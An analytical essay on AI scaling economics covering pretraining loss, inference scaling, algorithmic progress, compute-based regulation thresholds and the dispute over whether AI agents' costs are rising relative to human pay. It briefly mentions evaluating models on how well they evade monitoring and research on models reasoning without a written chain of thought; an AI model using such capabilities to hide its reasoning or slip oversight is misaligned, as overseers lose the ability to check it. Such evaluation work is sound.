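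Smaller training runs also mean a smaller training overhang. Assuming the Chinchilla ratio and 500 tokens per minute of human thought, the compute from a 10²⁶ FLOP run could produce about 210,000 human-years of work if used for inference, a tenth of what 10²⁸ FLOP would allow. Estimating the number of copies from a current frontier model's training compute therefore gives a much lower figure than Steinhardt's, even before accounting for long reasoning.

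### GPT-4.5 and its smaller successor

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, in February 2025, and many users were disappointed. In OpenAI's own tests, it solved 36.7% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model already on sale.

Later disclosures make it possible to compare the two routes more directly, using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in a test text, take the probability pᵢ that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

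loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, reports the losses of OpenAI models on a sample of the company's own code. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically assigned the correct token a probability of e^−0.904, or about 40%. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.876, which corresponds to about 42%.

Kaplan set such losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

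| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are not comparable because each company used its own test text. Better pretraining raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 10 points above GPT-4o's. OpenAI's o1 gained 15.5 points with no improvement in pretraining loss, but this gain includes the effect of extra inference compute, since reasoning models get their scores by writing long answers.

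GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to the techniques behind reasoning models, which made it possible to match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. Developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training can get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI based the tenfold estimate on limited data, and the saving varies with the benchmark.

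Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because reinforcement learning requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and because OpenAI was short of time as competitors were overtaking it at coding. The saving applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop in total than GPT-4.5.

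GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about as much as the frontier advances in a typical year. A forecaster who knew only the two models' training compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 higher.

### Pretraining picks up again

In October 2025, Ord treated pretraining growth as having stalled, and OpenAI's data largely support this for that company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

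Pretraining loss began to fall quickly in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data and finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached a loss of 0.761. Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 through three versions of Sonnet, then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and to 0.237 with Fable 5.2.

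gw (2026) offers a fairly mundane explanation for OpenAI's jump in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. The jump could also reflect a measurement problem, as Ord suspected. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from larger training runs without knowing each model's training compute, which Raschka would also like to see.

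From 2024 to 2025, capability rose while pretraining loss barely moved. In 2026 the loss fell several times faster, but capability improved at closer to its earlier pace. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR found no equivalent acceleration in measures of what the models can do. Forecasts that predict capability from pretraining therefore fit neither period.

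### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Kaplan explains the small training runs by arguing that capability growth in recent years has come mainly from algorithmic progress, meaning any improvement in method or data that lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. He suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments and producing training data use so much of it.

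Independent estimates agree that algorithmic progress is fast but disagree widely on the rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for a rate ten times higher, but it measures the fall in compute needed to reproduce a capability that an earlier model already had. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a guess that algorithms account for 60% or 80% of all AI progress.

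The one controlled experiment among these sources gives a much lower figure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, with one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two effects multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But the largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and the experiment excluded reinforcement learning and everything companies keep private.

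The assumed rate of progress makes a large difference. At sixfold a year, three years of progress make a 10²⁶ FLOP run equivalent to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2023 methods, already more than Steinhardt projected for 2030. At 1.9-fold a year, the same run is equivalent to only 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Reasoning models make the higher estimates of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. In a discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, one participant notes that training compute used to be a good proxy for the cost of reaching a capability, but that inference compute no longer tracks training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model to write thirty times as much before answering, and its scores rise. An estimate based on training FLOP counts the whole rise as algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from extra compute that the user pays for with every question.

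### How much has to be paid for at every use

Separating the two requires comparing a reasoning model with the model it started from. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and assumes that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It plots benchmark scores against answer length in tokens, on a logarithmic scale. The reasoning model's results at different lengths fall close to a straight line, as in OpenAI's charts for o1.

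The older model's single result was slightly below the line. Ord calls this gap the RL boost, which is the gain from reinforcement learning when both models write equally long answers. The rest of the gain comes from moving along the line, from the older model's answer length to the longest chains of thought the new model can use, and Ord attributes it to inference scaling.

| Benchmark | RL boost (percentage points) | Gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
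|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice papers for the AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest chains were up to 30 times as long as the older model's answers on MATH, and more than ten times as long on GPQA Diamond. The 92% figure depends partly on assuming a straight line, which cannot hold near 0% or 100%. Ord found that the RL boost was still much smaller than the gain from longer answers when he used curved fits.

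Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same pair of models and, as Ord reports, credited about half the gain to each source. They compared the older model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode off, and attributed the whole difference to training. But even with thinking off, the newer model wrote chains of thought about twice as long as the older one's. They mentioned this as a source of uncertainty, and Ord accounted for it in the calculation.

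The two estimates are closer than they look, because most of the disagreement is over how to classify the extra text that a model writes by default. On MATH, a gain of 28 points from a 30-fold increase in length means about 19 points for each tenfold increase, or nearly 6 for each doubling. Adding those 6 points to the RL boost gives 12 of 34 points, or 35%, in a comparison like Ho and Berg's. The same calculation gives up to 56% on GPQA Diamond.

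Ord recognizes that one pair of models is thin evidence and calls for the same analysis at other companies. His assumption about the base model has held up fairly well, since Anthropic later reported a pretraining loss of 0.279 for both versions. However, all three benchmarks consist of questions with definite answers, where reasoning helps most.

The 82% is best understood as the share of the improvement that disappears if a user refuses to pay for long answers. It does not mean that reinforcement learning matters little, because without that training the older model had no good way to use 30 times as many tokens in a single chain.

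### Whether the cost stays

Ord's figures describe one generation of models, and developers can shift some of the compute from inference back to training. One method is distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's outputs. Guo and colleagues did this with R1. After training on R1's worked solutions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 55.5% of the 2024 AIME problems, using about a fifth of R1's compute per token. A 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6%, while the same base model reached only 47% when trained directly with reinforcement learning instead. The distilled models still write long chains of thought, so distillation reduced the compute per token but did little to reduce the number of tokens.

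Stronger pretraining may reduce the number of reasoning tokens a model needs. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. According to 机器之心's summary of the result, models can complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. A question that needed thousands of tokens in 2025 may therefore need few or none from a later model. Developers will presumably use long reasoning on whatever is still too hard, so the newest abilities could still require many tokens even as the number needed for any particular ability falls.

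Distillation, in which a small model is trained on text written by a large one, also complicates the count of training compute. Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Nesov thinks some of the 2026 Opus models may have been distilled from Mythos. If so, a training run below 10²⁶ FLOP could depend on an earlier run well above that.

Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disagrees with Ord. One reader suggested checking whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the length of the tasks models can complete. If it doesn't, models are doing more work per dollar, even if each answer costs more.

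### How far reinforcement learning scales

Ord followed his decomposition with a second argument in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), based on the two charts OpenAI had published for o1. He estimated that accuracy rose about half as steeply with training compute as with inference compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points, halving that number squares the factor by which compute must grow for a given gain. By his estimate, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning training compute.

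He then combined this with older estimates that increasing inference compute a thousandfold improves performance about as much as increasing pretraining compute a hundredfold, which was roughly the step between GPT generations. By these estimates, matching the gain from one generation through reinforcement learning alone would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

Developers could afford such increases only because reinforcement learning started so small. When it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, scaling it tenfold raises total training compute by about 9%, and scaling it a hundredfold roughly doubles the total. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by five and a half, and each one after that multiplies it nearly tenfold. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were scaling reinforcement learning tenfold every four months, and in September 2025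 it expected that they could not sustain that rate for much more than a year. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* described the likely result as a one-time gain that would bring later progress forward by less than a year.

Ord's slope comes from a single company's charts with no numbers on the compute axes. The most systematic public evidence is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted the success rate R after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

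R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If B is 1, the model has made 9% of the gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. The middle of such a curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so o1's results fit this pattern as well as they fit Ord's.

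Khatri and colleagues found that some choices in the training method raise the performance ceiling, while many others mainly affect how quickly the model approaches it. Their recipe, ScaleRL, scaled predictably enough for them to extrapolate from the early part of a run to 100,000 GPU-hours. They mostly measured success on unseen problems of the same kind as the training problems, so their results are little evidence of how far the skill carries over to other work. If their curves are typical, a developer that keeps adding compute to one recipe will run out of gains, but it can make further gains with a better base model, a better recipe or harder problems.

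The slowdown that Ord's argument suggested had not appeared by late 2026. The AECI scores of leading Claude models rose about 16 points a year between June 2024 and February 2025, and about 22 points a year from then until Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a longer acceleration, driven by reasoning models, with strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. The acceleration may have begun slightly before those models, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, five months before o1. Pretraining improved again in 2026, so the continued pace doesn't show that reinforcement learning scales better than Ord thought.

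### Thresholds set in training FLOP

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators chose training compute because it was easy to measure and seemed a reasonable guide to what a model could do, as the 2023 forecasters had also assumed.

Ord argued in his February 2025 essay that inference scaling undermines rules based on training-compute thresholds. A model trained with less compute than the threshold can perform like one above it if it uses enough inference compute on each task. In MIRI's comparison on GPQA Diamond, making up for a tenfold gap in training compute took about 14 times as many tokens.

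That ratio gives some support to the case for training-compute thresholds. If it held over a wider range, making up for a hundredfold gap in training compute would take about 200 times as many tokens, and a thousandfold gap about 2,700 times as many. Few developers could afford to offer a service that used so many tokens, so a threshold would still separate models that are cheap to use widely from those that are not. As with stolen weights, the exception is someone who needs only a few dangerous answers and so might be able to afford the extra tokens.

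Algorithmic progress causes a larger problem, because it accumulates even if nobody spends more on inference. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that first required 10²⁶ FLOP requires about 5 × 10²³ three years later. When Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed the size of the Claude training runs, he warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had supported that threshold for SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently. Sacks objects that a threshold of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers and give an advantage to the best-funded laboratories.

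Many proposals for international agreements face the same difficulty because they depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, which would let countries publish algorithmic advances because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less than 10²⁶ FLOP, more clusters are big enough to train one. Nesov replied that the danger depends on which capabilities matter. He estimated that even with the methods of late 2026, a model as strong as Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

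Pachocki has proposed that developers set common limits based on pretraining loss instead, along with other measurements. Loss reflects improvements in data and algorithms, which a FLOP count does not, but it misses the gains from reinforcement learning and long reasoning. By Kaplan's figures, a limit on loss alone, set between 0.876 and 0.902, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. He would keep loss as an early warning and add tests of the finished models, including how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research.

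## The dispute over what a task costs, 2025 to 2026

Ord argued in October 2025 that most of the recent gains on hard benchmarks come from longer answers. If he is right, someone has to pay for those gains again at every use. Two months later he presented evidence that the best AI agents were becoming as expensive as the engineers whose work they might do. In 2026 another analyst reanalyzed data from the same tests and concluded that agents cost about 3% of what a person would, with no upward trend. Both accepted that a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, but they disagreed about the cost of the newest and longest tasks that models can do.

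### Price per token, tokens per task and the cost ratio

Once the number of tokens per minute of human work varies, a buyer has to know the price of a token, how many tokens the task takes and what a person would charge for it. Together these give the cost ratio, which is what a model's inference costs on a task divided by what a person would be paid to do it:

cost ratio = (price per token × tokens per task) / (hours a person needs × hourly wage)

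At Steinhardt's 500 tokens a minute, a software task that takes an engineer an hour and a half should require 45,000 tokens from a model. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's price series, so a forecaster at the time would have expected the task to cost about $1.70. That figure is hypothetical, since GPT-4 could rarely finish such a task. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, which buys about 230,000 tokens at an average price of about $5.60 per million.

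Between the two models, the price of a token fell almost sevenfold while the number of tokens rose fivefold, so the cost of the task fell by only a quarter. If GPT-5 had used a million tokens per hour of human work, the top of Epoch AI's range, the task would have cost $8.40, five times the 2023 figure. An engineer paid $120 an hour would charge $180 for it. The model's cost is therefore 0.9% of the engineer's on the 2023 assumptions, 0.7% at GPT-5's median and 4.7% at the top of the range.

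### How fast a fixed score gets cheaper

Token prices are easy to observe but can be misread, partly because buyers move between model tiers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports figures from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. Some of that drop came from price cuts, such as OpenAI's 80% reduction for GPT-5.6 Luna, and some came from customers switching to simpler models.

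Measuring progress in cost requires holding quality fixed, so in 2025 Epoch AI tracked the lowest token price among models that reached a given benchmark score. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 at $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, the small model Phi 4 scored 53% at 12 cents. The fitted trend for matching GPT-4's score was a 40-fold fall in price each year, and the trends for other scores and benchmarks ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. But because the series tracks the price per token, two models with the same token price look equally cheap even if one writes thirty times as much to reach the score.

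Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. For GPQA Diamond, their largest sample, they had 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted

log(cost of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

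where logit(score) = ln(score / (1 − score)), a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the cost changes among models with equal scores. If the logarithm is natural and β₂ is −2 per year, the cost falls by a factor of e², or 7.4, each year.

Their main sample left out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. In that sample, the cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They estimated from open-weight models that better algorithms account for about a threefold annual fall, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Anyone can host such models, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of running them.

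The newest estimate, published in September 2026, is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, based it on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. In a summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) add that the cost falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a level, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

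Their most extreme example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. It cost 30 cents a question with a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025, and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. (They call the earlier model o3, but the date is that of o3-mini.)

| Estimate | What is priced | Held fixed | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du | a token | tier of model | about 1.9-fold (economy), 1.6-fold (mid-tier) |
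| Epoch AI, 2025 | a token | benchmark score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a benchmark run | benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | a benchmark question | benchmark score | 13-fold |

Even the last two rows may overstate how fast useful work gets cheaper. One reader of the summary pointed out that in production a buyer also pays for retries, checking and the person who approves the result. Another asked how much of the fall in price comes from AI companies selling at a loss.

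The number of tokens needed for a task can also fall. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold because each token was almost three times as expensive, so a buyer who looked only at token prices would have thought that AI was getting more expensive.

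### Why the frontier costs more each year

The cost of reaching any given score was falling, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. If today's best score costs $1 to reach, the same score might cost 10 to 20 cents in a year, while the best score available then would cost $3 to $18. Larger models and longer reasoning account for the increase. The most extreme example in their paper is o3's record on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which cost about $3,000 a task by the earliest estimate.

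They also estimated how much of the improvement depended on higher spending. When they held the cost of the run constant, scores on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast. Holding cost constant made much less difference on the OTIS Mock AIME, where Ord had attributed 92% of one model's gain to longer answers. The two findings are compatible because Ord compared two models by the number of tokens they wrote, while Gundlach and colleagues compared many models by what those tokens cost. If token prices fall fast enough, models can write far longer answers without a proportional rise in cost.

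Neither result includes the price of human work. A benchmark run that costs ten times more than last year's is a bad sign if a person could answer the same questions for less, but the expense is trivial if a person would cost a thousand times as much as the run.

### Ord's hourly rates for AI agents

The main attempt to include the human price was Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published on 22 December 2025. It builds on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR had found that this length was growing exponentially, and Ord asked whether the cost was growing faster. He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If a task that takes a person two hours costs $20 with a model, the hourly cost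 is $10, however long the model takes.

Ord had asked METR what its tests cost, but METR explained that the totals would mislead him. To measure each model's best performance, METR runs it until extra compute stops helping, and often well beyond that point. Ord therefore used a chart METR had released with its evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the time horizon each model reaches at different costs per task.

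Both axes of the chart are logarithmic. If H(c) is the horizon a model reaches with a budget of c dollars per task, its hourly cost is c/H(c), and every straight line with a slope of 1 joins points with the same hourly cost. The costs of human engineers closely follow such a line, at $120 an hour at best, because a task eight times longer costs about eight times as much. A model's curve starts with a slope above 1, then flattens. The hourly cost is lowest where the slope passes through 1, which Ord calls the sweet spot. He puts the saturation point, where the plateau starts, at a slope of 0.1, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only about 1%.

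All the models were cheaper than the engineer at their sweet spots. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about 40 cents an hour, and o3, the most expensive, cost $40. The models cost far more near their limits. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour for tasks of two hours, so the cost per task rose from about $10 to $240 for a task less than three times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time, o3 cost $350 an hour, nearly three times as much as the engineer.

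Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend partly reflected unsustainable growth in spending. He compared the frontier to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

He was puzzled, though, that OpenAI's reasoning models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's. METR's page suggested that METR had estimated their prices from o1's, so he thought the true costs might be several times lower and warned against relying on the comparison with human pay. The published prices support his suspicion, since OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1 and $10 for GPT-5. If output tokens made up most of the bill, GPT-5's two-hour tasks cost about $20 an hour instead of $120. o3 would fall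 below the engineer's rate if its true cost were less than a third of the estimate. A later METR chart, which measures tokens instead of dollars, also shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others.

### Larger tasks or a larger share of the wage

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt argued that people were using "inference scaling" to mean both using more compute because tasks have become larger and spending more on compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task.

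Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $4, and its successor does an eight-hour task for $32. An engineer would charge $120 for the first task and $960 for the second, so both costs rise eightfold and the agent still costs 3.3% as much as the engineer. Developers could repeat this kind of progress indefinitely without making AI less competitive. But if the successor needs $320 for the eight-hour task, it costs 33% as much as the engineer, and another tenfold increase would make it more expensive. Greenblatt reserves the term inference scaling for this kind of increase, because developers can use up the gap between AI and human costs only once.

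He expects a model's cost, like a person's, to rise in proportion to the task's length until the task becomes too hard for the model. Beyond that point, each extra hour of work takes a disproportionate amount of compute. A better model mainly extends the proportional range. On work that is easy to check, there may also be a wide intermediate range in which, for example, eight times the compute doubles the horizon. Each doubling would then quadruple the ratio of the model's cost to a person's.

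Redwood Research's charts of this use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but aren't evidence of which kind of progress occurred. Greenblatt suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came from models handling larger tasks at a similar cost ratio. He made an exception for the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where he thought some key advances let models make good use of much more compute relative to human cost.

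His distinction means that a rising cost per task is harmless by itself, and that Ord's case depends on whether the hourly cost is rising too. It does not refute Ord, who already calculates an hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task by its length.

### The 2026 reanalysis of METR's data

A 2026 reanalysis on Redwood Research's blog, the source of the $1.29 figure for GPT-5, tested whether agents' costs were rising relative to human pay. It used METR's public records of individual attempts instead of the summary chart. It estimated the cost of each attempt from its token count and the model's prices, then divided that by the cost of paying a human to do the same task.

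For current frontier models, the median cost ratio was about 3% on successful attempts at tasks close to each model's 50% time horizon. This median had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Among successful attempts by the same model, longer tasks did not have higher cost ratios than shorter ones.

The author then asked how fast horizons would have grown if companies had refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of human cost. The chance that a model completes a task within the limit is

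P(success and affordable) = P(success) × P(affordable, given success)

The affordable time horizon is the length of the longest task for which this chance is at least 50%. From 2024 onwards, the horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, or grew 12- to 16-fold a year, whether spending was unlimited or limited to 1/4, 1/8 or 1/32 of human cost. Even the strictest limit, about 3% of human cost, made little difference to the trend.

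Ord's figures are much higher partly because he divides a maximum by something closer to an average. His budget is the most a model may spend on any task, while the 50% time horizon comes from a curve fitted to successes and failures on tasks of every length. When a larger budget lets the model complete some eight-hour tasks, those successes shift the whole curve towards longer tasks and lengthen the horizon. For GPT-5, budgets above $10 lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 3.5, mostly through successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Dividing that budget by the horizon therefore treats the cost of a very long task as the cost of a much shorter one.

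With the reanalysis's data and prices, Ord's method gives rates of $5 to $59 an hour, which are 9 to 64 times the median hourly costs of the successful attempts near each model's horizon. The author argues that because the size of the error varies so much between models, the method cannot reliably show a trend either. Even the highest of these rates, $59, is less than half the hourly rate Ord uses for a human engineer, so replacing the old price estimates removes the claim that agents cost as much as people, even under Ord's method.

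The criticism is persuasive about typical costs. Ord's figures are still of practical use because they show how large a budget a user must be ready to authorize to get everything a model can do. Most tasks will use only a small part of that budget.

### What the 3% leaves out

The 3% figure is also subject to a selection effect, as its author acknowledges. A model may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap for it, especially among long tasks, so its successes may not represent the work a company needs done. The author therefore gives more weight to the trend than to the level, and repeated the analysis at each model's 80% time horizon, where models complete most tasks and selection can have less effect. Cost ratios stayed well below 1 and did not rise, although o1 and its preview version were noticeably more expensive.

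Failed attempts also cost money. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, and a success costs s and a failure f, the average cost of getting one success is

s + f × (1 − q)/q

At the 50% horizon, this is s + f. Including failures raised the median cost ratios of o1-preview, o1 and o3, which incur high costs on tasks they never finish, but barely changed the ratios of most other models.

The test with spending limits is less affected by both problems. It counts an expensive success as a failure, so it doesn't require guessing what the failed attempts would have cost to complete. A company that applied the limit would also stop every failing attempt at 1/32 of the human cost. With a 50% success rate, it would pay for two attempts per success on average, which would total at most 1/16 of the human cost.

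That still assumes the company can tell which attempts succeeded. METR's tasks come with a way to score the result, but for much ordinary work someone has to read the result. If checking an attempt takes a tenth of the time that doing the task would, and half the attempts fail, each success requires two checks. These add 20% of the human cost, more than three times the limit on inference. The cost ratio can therefore be low and stable even when most of the cost of using an agent is human supervision.

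The data have other flaws. Besides assuming an even split between input and output tokens, the author used substitute prices for a few models. The program that runs the agent also differed between models, which can affect token use. The agents weren't told to save money, so some tasks could probably have cost less. These problems could easily shift the 3% figure, but they could hide a strong upward trend only if they changed costs several-fold and in a pattern that happened to follow release dates.

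### When people become the cheaper option

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed a measure that includes cost, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. METR noted that the time horizon doesn't fully specify how much an agent may spend. This matters mainly if the agent is still improving when its cost approaches a person's pay.

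The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that shortening the training time by a further 1% takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. It then gave agents the contest's code from March 2026, which trained the model in about 86 seconds, and spent more than $10,000 on six long runs.

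GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their apparent gains vanished when METR measured them again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did improve the code. Across the runs, expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which is what it costs for humans to achieve an improvement of just over 1%. The agents found some gains cheaply and then stopped finding more, as METR would expect if they can find only certain kinds of improvement. Running such an agent twice does not double the gain, because the second run looks for the same kinds of improvement.

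Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper tokens alone would not have helped much. METR thought its setup was wasteful, but judged from the shape of the curves that a more efficient one would not dramatically change the horizons. The result comes from a single, unusually well-optimized problem, but it shows that an agent can be much cheaper than a person on every task it completes and still be a poor way to spend a large budget. A median cost ratio among successful attempts does not capture this limit.

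### What each side expects for 2027

Ord's argument implies that the best agents of 2027 will reach their full time horizons only at budgets close to or above human pay, and that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend. If the reanalysis is right, inference will continue to cost a few percent of human pay, and companies will be able to afford the work at about the time models become able to do it. Spending more per task would only bring that date forward. For a task that takes an engineer 160 hours at $120 an hour, Ord's argument implies an inference bill of $19,200 or more, while the reanalysis implies about $580.

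80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes a stronger form of the pessimistic view. On this view, going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world lacks the chips to give models 10 or 100 minutes on ordinary questions, so the gains of 2024 and 2025 could not continue into 2026 and 2027. This prediction was wrong about the overall pace of progress in 2026, when capabilities kept improving at least as fast as before, though better pretraining contributed to that.

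Ord had become more cautious. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described his result as "weak evidence of a noisy trend". He still expected cost to limit how far developers could rely on inference, and thought they would partly return to pretraining. The rapid fall in pretraining loss during 2026 fits that expectation.

A new ability that is too expensive at first may soon become affordable. If it initially costs k times as much as a person doing the same work, and its cost falls g-fold a year, it will match the human price after ln k / ln g years. An ability that starts at three times the human price would take about five months to match it at Roodman's 13-fold rate, and eight months at a fivefold rate. Each doubling of the starting price adds three to five months. For this delay to keep growing, as Ord expects, new abilities would have to start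 at ever higher multiples of the human price.

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord, in February 2026, was that the cost of a given task falls over time. In its most optimistic example, a piece of software that an AI could first build for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. But it cautioned that the decline might slow, because models below a certain size may never be good general agents, and small models trained on the output of larger ones do better on benchmarks than in practice.

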